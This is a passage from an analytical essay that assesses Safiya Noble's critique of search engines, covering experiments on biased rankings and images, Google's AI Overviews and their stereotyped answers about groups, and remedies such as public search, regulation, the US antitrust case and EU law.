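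Their audit suggests that such pages were common. In a job where half the workers were women, women would make up 42% of the people pictured, slightly less than the 45% in the earlier audit by Kay and colleagues. In a job where 22% of the workers were people of colour, about the average for the American workforce, they would make up 16% of the people pictured.

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024), in *Finding the white male*, showed 304 Americans and 303 Britons a mock Google page about their own lower house of parliament for at least 20 seconds. Nine of the page's eleven pictures showed people, with either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for every woman. People who saw the male-dominated page estimated the share of women in the house about 11 percentage points lower than those who saw the balanced page, a large effect (0.93 standard deviations).

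Neither page was accurate. Women made up about 29% of the US House of Representatives, so for Americans the balanced page showed far too many women and the other far too few. Yet across both countries, people who saw the balanced page guessed almost exactly right on average, while those who saw the other page guessed about 11 points too low. A page that matched the real proportions would have been a useful third condition.

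The male-dominated page was also much more skewed than Google's results typically are. In an audit of 56 countries, Rohrbach and colleagues found that women made up about 29% of the people in Google's pictures of lower houses, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. Google showed clearly too few women for 20 of 84 legislative chambers and clearly too many for 21. Its pictures of the US House were close to the actual proportion. The experiment is good evidence of what a badly skewed page can do, but most of Google's real pages on this subject would have misled people far less.

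A further experiment with 781 Americans varied race as well as gender. Pages with fewer non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share of the House by 7 to 10 points, compared with a page balanced by race and gender. All the skewed pages also lowered estimates for non-white women, but only the page with fewer women and fewer non-white politicians brought those estimates significantly below the true figure. Researchers could miss this if their audit or experiment varied only race or only gender.

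Rohrbach and colleagues also argue that people who underestimate a group's presence in politics think its candidates are less able to win. The link is plausible, but the experimenters randomly assigned only the pages people saw, not what they believed. Among people who saw the same page, those who gave lower estimates may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how pessimistic they were about politics in general.

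### Changing only the order

Noble's book cites a different kind of experiment, in which everyone could open the same pages and only the ranking differed. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in an Australian election that most of them knew little about. Participants voted in a mock ballot, used a mock search engine for some minutes, and voted again. One group saw pages favouring Gillard at the top of the results, another saw pages favouring Abbott at the top, and a control group saw the pages in a mixed order.

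Epstein (2023) reprinted the full paper with his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The table combines the two groups that saw slanted rankings in each of the first four experiments. The last column is a new calculation from the published counts.

| Experiment | People in the slanted groups | For the favoured candidate before | After | Published increase | Net gain per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
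| 1 | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 |
| 2 | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 |
| 3 | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 |

The published figure is the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, which makes the effect look about twice as large as it does in the last column. Even so, 19 people in 100 is a large shift for a change in the order of some links. The fourth experiment is the most convincing because it drew on all 50 states and its control group provides a check. That group shifted towards Gillard by 44 votes out of 700, even though its rankings weren't slanted. After allowing for this drift, the slanted rankings won about 130 extra votes in 700 for whichever candidate they favoured.

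Epstein and Robertson had put one result favouring the other candidate in third place to make the slant harder to notice. Only 120 of the 1,400 people in the slanted groups showed any sign of noticing. The increase was 45% among these 120 and 36% among the rest, and the researchers suggest that noticing made people easier to influence. But the margins of error overlap, so the difference could easily be chance.

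The effect was much smaller in a real election. During India's 2014 general election, 2,150 undecided voters saw rankings that favoured one of three leading candidates, all of whom they knew well. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6%. If about a third of the voters backed that candidate beforehand, the net gain was three or four voters in every 100.

The paper's abstract nevertheless says that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more" (*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*). The Indian figure reaches 19.8% only after Epstein and Robertson exclude 56 people whose responses went against the ranking, on the reasoning that a search company could avoid showing slanted rankings to such people. But some voters change their minds for unrelated reasons, in both directions. Excluding only those who moved against the ranking means that voters who moved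 with it for unrelated reasons are still counted as influenced by it.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment in 2016 on other topics, with a total of 1,137 Americans. Support for the view that the search results favoured rose by 25% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 31% on fracking, and 18% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. On artificial intelligence, that meant 155 supporters instead of 124, or 13 more in every 100 people. The researchers had turned away anyone with strong opinions on the topic, and they tested people immediately after the search. Epstein led this replication himself, so it is weaker support than a similar result from researchers with no stake in the original finding.

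In an article for ProMarket, Epstein claims that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. His experiments can't establish that, because he would also need to show that Google's real rankings favoured one side in those elections, that the effect lasted until people voted, and that it was larger than the winning margin. His research does show that a slanted ranking could matter in a close race, particularly among undecided voters who know little about the candidates.

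The finding that position alone can influence undecided people is useful for Noble's argument, but these participants were comparing arguments for two sides. A pornographic listing contains no argument, and someone who sees it while looking for something else may dismiss it or be disgusted.

### Dylann Roof's search

Noble's most disturbing example of a search affecting someone's beliefs is Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, on 17 June 2015. In a manifesto posted online, Roof traced his views to the case of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead in Florida in 2012. Roof wrote that he read about the case on Wikipedia and decided that Zimmerman was in the right. He then typed "black on White crime" into Google. "I have never been the same since that day," he wrote. By his account, the first site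 he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about Black people murdering white people.

Noble infers that Google led Dylann Roof, a young man with a question about race, to racist propaganda. She points out that his search did not take him to scholarship on the history of such claims, or to FBI statistics, which show that other white people commit most violence against white Americans. She is cautious about cause, though. She describes the searches as alleged and recognises that Roof's choice of words already framed race relations as a matter of Black crime. She objects that the results did nothing to challenge that framing.

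The main evidence for how the search affected Roof is his own account, which he had reasons to shape. He was justifying a massacre and hoping to persuade others, so it suited him to present his racism as a conclusion he had drawn from facts. He had also sided with Zimmerman before he searched. But he had little reason to invent the search itself, and white supremacist sites did use the phrase he typed, so it's plausible that one of them ranked first.

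Showing that the results helped cause the murders would require a copy of the results page Roof saw, or at least copies from around the same date. It would also require evidence of what he would have done if he hadn't seen it. He might have found the same group a week later through a forum or a friend. If Google had shown him crime statistics first, he might have believed them or scrolled past them to the page he wanted. The experiments on ranking can't settle this, because the people in them had no strong views and were choosing between candidates or opinions.

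Many other people must have typed similar words without killing anyone, so the results can't have been enough by themselves. They could still have been one of several necessary causes. An experiment could hardly detect such an effect, even if it were ethical. Suppose a page doubled a person's risk of committing such a crime, from one in a million to two in a million. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would almost certainly record no such crimes in either.

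Researchers could instead measure beliefs and behavior that are more common than violence and might lead to it. They could recruit adults who already search for such phrases, show some of them official statistics first and others the usual results, and ask both groups some weeks later how much crime they think Black people commit against white people. With permission, they could also record whether people went back to racist sites. This would test Noble's inference about misinformation, but it wouldn't show why Roof became a murderer.

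### How close do the experiments come to the 2011 page?

None of these experiments showed people sexualised text results for a racial group, and none tested pictures of Black women separately from those of other women of colour. Rohrbach and colleagues came closest by combining race and gender, but they counted Black, Asian and Hispanic women as one group. The stereotypes Noble describes are specific to Black women, so an average over all three groups could hide them.

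One reason is that researchers can compare results for occupations with government statistics. These record how many plumbers are women, for example, so a researcher can say exactly how far a page of results departs from reality. There is no official figure for what share of pages about Black girls should concern school, music or hair. Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, criticise earlier research on images for relying on narrow, hand-picked queries such as "doctor" and "engineer". When they studied more general searches for people, the results mostly showed younger people with light skin, according to a summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). The 2026 paper audits pictures made by AI image generators and does not test how those pictures affect viewers.

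Researchers could test the effect of the 2011 page directly on adults who agreed to see it. One group would see Noble's saved page with the explicit pictures removed, and another would see a page from after the 2012 repair. A few weeks later, half of each group would read about a Black schoolgirl who reports harassment by a teacher, and the other half would read the same story about a white girl, to check whether the page affected views of Black girls in particular. All participants would judge how credible the girl is and how much help she needs.

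Such a study would need about 400 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. If a third dropped out before the follow-up, researchers would have to start with about 600 in each. Testing whether the page changed judgements of the Black girl more than those of the white girl would take even more people. By contrast, about 20 people in each group would have been enough to detect the large immediate effect that Rohrbach and colleagues found.

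A test of outsiders' beliefs would still miss some of the harm that concerned Noble, because a girl who searches for girls like herself and finds pornography can be hurt even if nobody thinks worse of her. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, 2,197 people rated how harmful they found examples of image results, some of which earlier research had identified as biased. People from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate them as severely harmful. People from marginalised racial groups did not show this pattern, but people's own experiences of discrimination did affect how they judged the results. A study of how Black girls respond to search results would therefore need to cover their past experiences of discrimination as well as the results they saw.

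## Do AI-written answers repeat the problem?

Many Google results pages now begin with an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model. Google began showing these to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and they now reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of overviews about health. The page Noble saved in 2011 was a selection of other people's words, whereas Google's own software writes the text of an overview.

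### How Google makes an AI Overview

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, based on patterns in the huge amount of text used to train it. For overviews, Google combines a version of its Gemini model with its ordinary search system. The process works roughly like this:

1. Someone types a query, such as "how do I look after natural hair".
2. The model generates several related queries, perhaps about washing, products and hairstyles, and Google runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out.
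3. Google's ranking systems retrieve pages from the index that match these queries.
4. The model writes one answer from the retrieved pages, with links to some of them. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.
5. Google shows the answer if its systems judge that it adds something to the ordinary results and is likely to be good.

Search engine optimisation can therefore still influence the answer by affecting which pages the model can use. Google tells site owners that optimisation still matters because its AI features depend on the same ranking systems as its search results.

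Google says in *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, later an exhibit in the antitrust case, that overviews only contain information "backed up by top web results". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this claim in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, using overviews from March and April 2026. Almost 30% of the sites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The cited sites had a higher average credibility rating (0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the first-page results (0.61), but only 60% of the cited links and about half of the ordinary ones had ratings.

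Xu and colleagues also used a separate AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, disagreed with one another on 1.4%, and did not mention 7%. The average overview contained 13 claims, so one or two lacked support. The true share of unsupported claims may be somewhat lower, because the researchers did not check cited social media posts, which could have supported some of them.

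A claim can pass this test and still be a stereotype. If an overview repeats a cited page's claim that Black women are angry, the claim counts as supported. The finding that 89% of claims had support is therefore no evidence that overviews treat groups fairly.

### One answer in place of ten links

In 2011, someone who disliked the first Google result for "black girls" could see nine others, including three blogs about the lives of Black women and girls. The order favoured pornography, but readers could still see that different people had written different things. An AI overview merges its sources into one answer, and readers may have to open the links to learn that the sources disagree.

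As a guest on a June 2024 podcast episode by Bender and Hanna (2024), *AI Overviews and Google's AdTech Empire*, Noble argued that AI summaries were "completely obliterating the possibility" that people would know a subject was contested. She pointed out that a library may hold thousands of volumes that dispute a single topic, and asked how a model settles on one view. In January 2024, she had told Social Science Space that tools like ChatGPT were taking search in the wrong direction by making it harder to tell advertising from trustworthy information.

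In a 2026 interview, the journalist Nilay Patel showed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, an AI overview that confidently recommended a Chromebook laptop, above links to Reddit and The New York Times that gave different answers. Pichai conceded that the overview was "more opinionated than it should be" for that query, Search Engine Journal reported.

The ordinary search results can also expose an error in an AI overview. When a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview said there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it, the man saw a headline about Hogan's death. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports this case and cites an analysis in which overviews were accurate about nine times in ten.

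Showing more disagreement isn't always better, though, because some disputed claims are false. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam found in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that overviews already lend support to some of these claims. If somebody asks whether Black girls feel less pain than white girls, an answer that presents two sides would do more harm than a plain no. Noble's objection works best against summaries that hide a real dispute, and it doesn't justify presenting a settled question as open.

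Overviews also weaken Google's usual defence that offensive words belong to the sites it links to. In July 2026 people complained that Google's answer to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differed in style from its answer to the same question about a Black doctor. Google blamed the websites behind the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Some Black patients want a Black doctor because other doctors have treated them badly, so the sources for the two questions may well differ. But Google chose the pages, and its model wrote the answer. NDTV's *Google Ai Overview* reports that a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google can be responsible for errors in overviews, in a case about summaries that allegedly linked two publishers to scams.

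### Alone with a Muslim

On 20 August 2026 Bhaskar Mitra, an information retrieval researcher in Montreal, saw an Instagram post about Google's AI Overview for the query "am alone with a muslim". He tried the query and got the hostile answer himself (Mitra, 2026, *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*). Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes a version with instructions for anyone "feeling unsafe or facing an emergency" to leave the area or call 911 immediately.

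When Mitra replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu", he did not get a similar warning. He adds that other people had reported harmful answers about other religions and identities. He suggests that results varied because Google may give different answers depending on the place, time and user, and may also choose the model's words partly at random instead of always taking the most likely ones. TechSpot reports that the same query can produce different overviews seconds apart.

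Mitra's search is good evidence that the answer in the Instagram post was real. This was worth checking because Google had said in 2024 that many screenshots of absurd overviews were fake. But his three searches don't show that Google treated Muslims worse than Christians or Hindus. If the warning appeared in 30% of searches for each religion, the chance that one search for each would produce it only for Muslims would be 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. Twenty searches for each would be much more informative.

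Other tests from the same month suggest a wider pattern. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, searched for "I'm alone with an African" and got advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, with similar advice about an Indian. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the same query about a Brit brought suggestions to offer tea and remark on the weather. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) reports that DW, which had audited image searches in 2021, also got warnings about Indian, Colombian and South African men but different answers about German and British men.

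Google admitted that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. It said the word "alone" was a cause of the warnings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the query about a Brit contained the same word. Unless the differences were due to chance, the name of the group also affected the answer.

Google has a good reason to react to "alone", since a frightened person may type only a few words. But it could have given the same safety advice whatever group the query named. Instead, for some groups, Google assumed danger that the query didn't mention. Noble had objected to a similar assumption in the results for "black girls".

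The warning could have come from the retrieved pages, from associations the model learned in training, or from a safety rule that Google added. The links beside the hostile answers would help identify the source. If none of the linked pages contained a warning about Muslims, Google would have little basis for blaming the websites.

The fault may have persisted after Google's first repairs. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2 October 2026) reported that changing one word in a query still changed the advice. The answer suggested ways to enjoy the time with a Belarusian, but suggested finding the police when the person was an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus. Life.ru receives Russian state funding and is a weak source, but anyone could have repeated its searches.

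These cases involve a stereotype of foreigners and Muslims as dangerous, and several of the queries specified men. They support Noble's general view that Google can present a prejudice as an answer, but they provide little evidence of how it describes Black women and girls.

### What the larger audits tested

Most large audits of AI Overviews have examined accuracy and safety rather than comparing groups. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, more than half of them about sport. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, tested 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. The vast majority of the overviews left out basic medical safeguards, according to *Does the Citation Matter?*, which extends this work to 3,611 health questions with marking schemes written by doctors.

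An audit by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, is closest to Noble's original concern about a child using a search engine. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with SafeSearch on and analysed over 2,100 AI responses, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*. They rated Google's AI answers an "Unacceptable Risk" for children, citing false information, instructions for making deepfakes and poor handling of mental health crises. Google disputes the report. Common Sense Media also found that 75% of American teenagers and preteens use the AI answers in search results.

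Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of overviews about Black girls and white girls. Common Sense Media could make one by adding matched questions, such as "what are Black girls like" and "what are white girls like", to its searches.

Researchers have studied race and gender more directly in other AI systems. Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *"Person" == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023). They had it make 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts about people of different genders, countries and continents. A program that detects explicit images gave higher explicitness scores to pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women than to pictures of women of other nationalities. This pattern resembles what DW found in Google's image results, though Stable Diffusion 2.1 is now several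 generations old.

A study of hiring had a different result. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' apparent race and sex assigned at random. The models tended to score women, including Black women, higher than equally qualified white men, and Black men lower. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Newer models may behave differently, but the study suggests that not every system will disadvantage the same group.

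### What Noble expects, and what Google says it does

Noble couldn't test AI Overviews before her podcast appearance in June 2024 because Google's sign-up page had rejected every email address she tried, so she repeated one of her old autocomplete searches. For "why are black women", Google now suggested "so fertile" and "so good at singing". The suggestions she printed in her book had included "angry", "loud" and "lazy". The new suggestions are less insulting, but they still assign traits to a whole group, and "so fertile" is also an old stereotype.

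She thinks AI-written answers will fail most often for groups that publish little about themselves. Her example is the search "Filipina grandmas", which returned pornography for a long time. She explained that Filipina grandmothers were not writing web pages about themselves, while the pornography industry was trying to claim every combination of words it could.

Google calls a shortage of good pages on a subject a "data void". In its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google gave this as the reason an overview had offered advice on how many rocks to eat. Hardly anyone had asked the question before, and one of the few pages to address it was satire. Noble accuses technology companies of minimising such errors as oddities. She considers wrong answers about people more serious, because a reader can easily spot that a horse doesn't have six legs but may not recognise a false statement about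 an unfamiliar group.

An overview is probably less likely than the 2011 page to contain pornography, since Google says it limits overviews on explicit, sensitive and dangerous topics. The greater risk may be a politely worded generalisation about a group, which a filter for explicit words would not catch.

Google's other stated safeguards include testing before launch and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. Search Engine Land reported in 2024 that Google said it made changes that would help with many queries, including new ones, and not just fix them one by one. Google also removes individual answers. *Google takes down incorrect AI answer* (deHahn, 2024) reports that in May 2024 it removed an overview that called Barack Obama the first Muslim president of the United States. Google warns users that AI responses may include mistakes, but the warning doesn't identify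 which statements to doubt.

Noble also argues that the advertising logic behind Google's results will influence what the model treats as valuable, asking, "How could it not?" Google says in its own advice that optimisation still matters, which supports part of her argument but doesn't show that buying advertisements gets a page into an overview.

### How often overviews appear, and who still clicks

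Estimates of how often overviews appear depend heavily on the queries. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from Virginia over 40 days, using a fresh browser each time.

| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All queries | 13.7% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Questions starting with "why" | 73.4% |
| Two-word queries | 3.4% |
| Politics | 7.5% |
| Health | 26.6% |

The search "Black girls" may seldom produce an overview because it has only two words, though many of the two-word searches in this sample were probably about sport and may be a poor guide. Noble also typed questions into autocomplete, such as "why are black women so". Questions produce overviews most often, though Google may withhold overviews for these ones as sensitive. An audit that only repeated her 2011 search could therefore miss most of what Google's model writes about Black women.

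The rate for politics may also be higher elsewhere. Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society reported in May 2026 that nearly half of the political and news searches studied by its researcher Shir Weinbrand produced an overview. The two studies used different queries, so the gap may not reflect a difference between countries.

When an overview appears, fewer people visit other sites. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on organic results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, but left users no more satisfied. They also cite another study's estimate that overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that clicks fell by about half when an overview appeared, according to Platformer's *The Google study that told us what we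 already suspected*. Pew observed people's ordinary browsing, so its larger figure could partly reflect the kinds of searches that bring up overviews rather than the overviews themselves. Google says the remaining clicks are "higher quality" because people spend longer on the sites they visit.

Google can still earn money from a search that sends nobody to another site. Xu and colleagues found that its advertisements still appeared on results pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview. At least half of the pages the overviews cited also carried advertising, and their publishers lose income when readers stop at the overview.

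For Black women and girls, losing visits could matter even when a summary is accurate. If an overview reduced clicks to Black Girls Code by 38%, as in the experiment, 38 of every 100 people who would have visited the site from a search would not. They might read a fair description of the group, but they wouldn't see how its members describe themselves.

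## Who should decide what a search shows?

Noble has little hope that Google will become a reliable guide to who people are. In an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing, she called it "disingenuous" to ask advertisers to behave like public information services, because that is not what their businesses are for. She wants taxpayers to fund alternatives, so that Google would be one limited tool among several. She told Social Science Space that she uses it to find cheap flights.

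Noble makes six main proposals in her book and interviews. The last column of the table gives a judgement about the page she saved in September 2011.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Would it have changed the 2011 page? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded search | Search engines depend on advertisers | Only with a different ranking rule, and only for people who used the public engine |
| Stronger regulation | Harmful results cost the company little | Perhaps, by making Google correct them sooner |
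| Breaking up monopolies | One company controls most searches | Probably not |
| A larger role for librarians | Nobody with relevant expertise reviews the results | Yes, if they had reviewed this query |
| Results that show their context | Readers can't easily tell what kind of page they are seeing | It would have labelled the links but left them in place |
| A right to have some records removed | Old or private material follows people around | No, because the query named a group and not a person |

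### A public search engine

Advertising probably didn't put pornography at the top of Google's results for "black girls" in 2011. Clicks, optimisation and a poor rule for ambiguous queries are more likely causes. All three could also affect a publicly funded engine, even though it would have no advertisers to please. Somebody would still have to choose the rule it used to rank pages for that query.

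If politicians chose what a search shows, the results for "immigrants" or "abortion" could change after every election. Members of Congress have fought to keep the subject heading "Illegal aliens" in library catalogues. An independent board, like those that run many public broadcasters, would reduce the danger, though politicians would still control its budget.

A better answer is to fund the index publicly and let many organisations rank the pages. In her book, Noble calls for redesigned web indexes and more search engines. An index is expensive to build, and Google's appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. With a public index, a search engine for schools could hide explicit pages unless the query contained a sexual word. Another engine could rank by clicks, and people could compare the two.

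The European Union has funded a small version of this, OpenWebSearch.eu, in which 14 European institutions received €8.5 million to build an open index. Google paid Apple about 2,000 times as much in 2022 alone, largely to remain the default search engine on Apple's devices. A public engine would need far more money than the EU project received, and it would also need users, since a better engine would not have helped the girls in Noble's family if they had never heard of it.

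### Librarians and labels

Noble told Social Science Space that librarians, scholars and teachers could curate search engines for particular purposes, separate from advertising. This would be difficult at Google's scale of more than five trillion searches a year. If a thousand librarians each reviewed 20 queries a day for 250 days, they would review five million.

But queries about groups of people are a much smaller set. At the same pace, one librarian could review all 1,694 queries in Urman and Makhortykh's audit in about 85 working days. The librarian might only need to record that "black girls" is not a request for pornography, and the ranking system could then choose the links. Librarians have prejudices too, as their old subject headings show, so they would need to publish these decisions and let people challenge them.

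Noble also imagines a results page that colours each link by the kind of page it leads to, with red for pornography, green for business and orange for entertainment. On the 2011 page, pornography would still have come first. A parent could have hidden everything red, but Google's filter for explicit content already offered something similar.

Labels would be more useful where readers can't tell what they are looking at. Noble told Adams that many white supremacist sites pass themselves off as news. She called them "cloaked websites", a term from the sociologist Jessie Daniels. A label naming the publisher could warn a reader who arrives without strong views. Someone would have to check the labels, because the owners of cloaked sites would lie about who they are.

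### What could the American government require?

In the same interview with Social Science Space, Noble compared search engines with cars and medicines. When those products cause harm, regulators can fine the company or take the product off the market. She also said that an oil company has to clean up after a spill.

American law makes this hard to apply to search results, because the Constitution protects speech and courts have treated rankings as speech. An Oklahoma court did so in the Search King case, and in 2014 a federal court in New York did the same for Baidu, a Chinese search engine that activists had accused of hiding pro-democracy writing from American users. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law requiring Google to rank Black Girls Code first.

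Free-speech protection may not cover every search ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to what users do. Google therefore has a reason to say in court that its rankings express a judgement, although it has often answered complaints by saying that they reflect the web. Calling them a judgement strengthens Google's claim to free speech but makes it harder for the company to disown the results.

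A separate law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material provided by others. So a girl hurt by an explicit listing could not normally sue Google over words a pornography company had written. An AI Overview is a harder case, because Google's own model writes the text. Repealing Section 230 would not have helped much with the 2011 page, because the girl would still have had to show that the listing broke some other law, and American law generally allows people to insult a group.

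Government can do more to protect children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages. If such a law had applied in every state in 2011, the sites in Noble's results would have had to turn children away, but Google would still have listed them. Government can also fund public alternatives and require companies to mark advertisements clearly. It can act against monopolies too, since competition law can restrict a company's contracts without controlling what it publishes.

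### *United States v. Google*

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and more states joined later. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of American searches, had a monopoly and had broken the law by using unfair means to protect it. Having a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States.

The unfair means were contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and in browsers. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, from the winning side's point of view:

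1. Google shared advertising revenue with Apple, other browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks in return for being the default. Apple received $20 billion in 2022.
2. Few people switch away from a default, and the contracts covered half of all searches in the market.
3. Rivals received fewer searches, so they had less data with which to improve.
4. Google's results stayed better and earned more, which helped it to pay for the next round of contracts.

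Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year and to offer rival products. The same limits apply to Google's Gemini app. Google must give approved competitors a single copy of some of its index data and some of its records of how people use search. For five years it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements. A competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its searches in the first year, and a lower share after that.

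Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for default placement. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that he thought a ban might harm small browser developers and raise the price of phones.

Mehta issued the final judgment in December 2025 (Sharma, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, 2026). Google appealed the following month (Bloomberg, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, seeking the ban on payments but not challenging the decision about Chrome. In May, MLex reported that Mehta had declined to suspend the data-sharing rules, which were still months from taking effect (*Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google has since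 complained that the government is demanding more than he ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). In the autumn, both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, so the appeals were still undecided at the start of that month (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

None of this litigation concerns how Google represents people. A search engine could have shown the 2011 results page without breaking competition law, whether it had won every user fairly or was small and had no market power.

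Noble also wants governments to break up the largest technology companies. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to do so. Forcing Google to sell Chrome would not have changed how it ranked pages. Separating search from search advertising would address Noble's argument more directly, but the government didn't ask for that.

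### Would more competitors show different results?

New competitors might repeat Google's choices. In the earlier example, where 400 of 1,000 searchers wanted pornography, a rival that ranked sites by the same click records would put the same five on top.

A rival search engine with different users might not show pornography in its first ten results. If only 100 of its 1,000 searchers wanted pornography, the five pornographic sites would get 20 clicks each and the other twenty sites would get 45 each, so no pornography would reach the first ten. The rival could lose that advantage if it filled the gaps in its own records with Google's, and it would certainly lose it on searches for which it bought Google's results.

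The best reply is that a rival can apply a different rule to the same records. It could learn from Google's clicks that "black girls" has several meanings and give each meaning one or two places in the results. As the earlier example showed, a page with one pornographic listing can satisfy more people than a page with five. Competition would give the rival a reason to try this, but perhaps a weak one, because most people choose a search engine for everyday queries about shops and the weather, and few would switch because another engine treated Black girls better.

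European rules on sharing data go further than the American ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records from Google at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to leave out more than 90% of the distinct queries. Rare queries matter for small groups, since a rival can't learn what people searching for "Filipina grandmas" want if the phrase is missing from its data. But a rare query can also identify the person who typed it, so sharing these queries conflicts with privacy.

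### Removing results about a person

The fourth chapter of Noble's book, "Searching for Protections from Search Engines", covers privacy, control over one's own data and the right to be forgotten, which Tuttle, in *Book Review*, identifies as central.

In 2014, the European Union's highest court ruled on the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who had found that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The court decided that people have the right to ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The search engine can refuse if the public has a strong enough interest in finding it. The linked pages stay online, and other searches can still lead to them.

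The right to have search results removed could help a woman whose name brings up sexual pictures that a former partner posted. It could also help a landlord who cheated his tenants ten years ago and is looking for new ones. Google makes the first decision in both cases, so the right gives it more of the power that Noble objects to. If Google refuses a request, the person can go to a regulator or a court, but if it grants the landlord's, his next tenant will probably never know that anything was removed.

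Intimate pictures published without consent need different removal rules from court records and news reports. The pictures tell the public almost nothing it needs to know, so removing them quickly does little harm. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 takes this approach, requiring websites that host users' posts to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. Court records and news reports need a slower procedure in which somebody argues for keeping them.

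### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to the regulation Noble wants. Its strictest rules apply to "very large online search engines", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission put Google Search in this category in April 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOSE*, reports that ChatGPT has since joined it, with 159 million users.

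These companies must look for "systemic risks", which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining systemic risk* as risks that arise from how a service is built and used. The Act's list includes harm to human dignity, children's rights and the right not to suffer discrimination. Each company must assess these risks every year, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

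The Act doesn't specify which page Google must put first. This avoids much of the objection to governments choosing results, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgment. The 2011 results page would have fitted the Act's list of risks well, but somebody at Google or its auditor would have had to think of searching for "black girls" to find it. In 2020, Google had a full-time team working on such problems, and its advertising tool was still suggesting pornography for those words.

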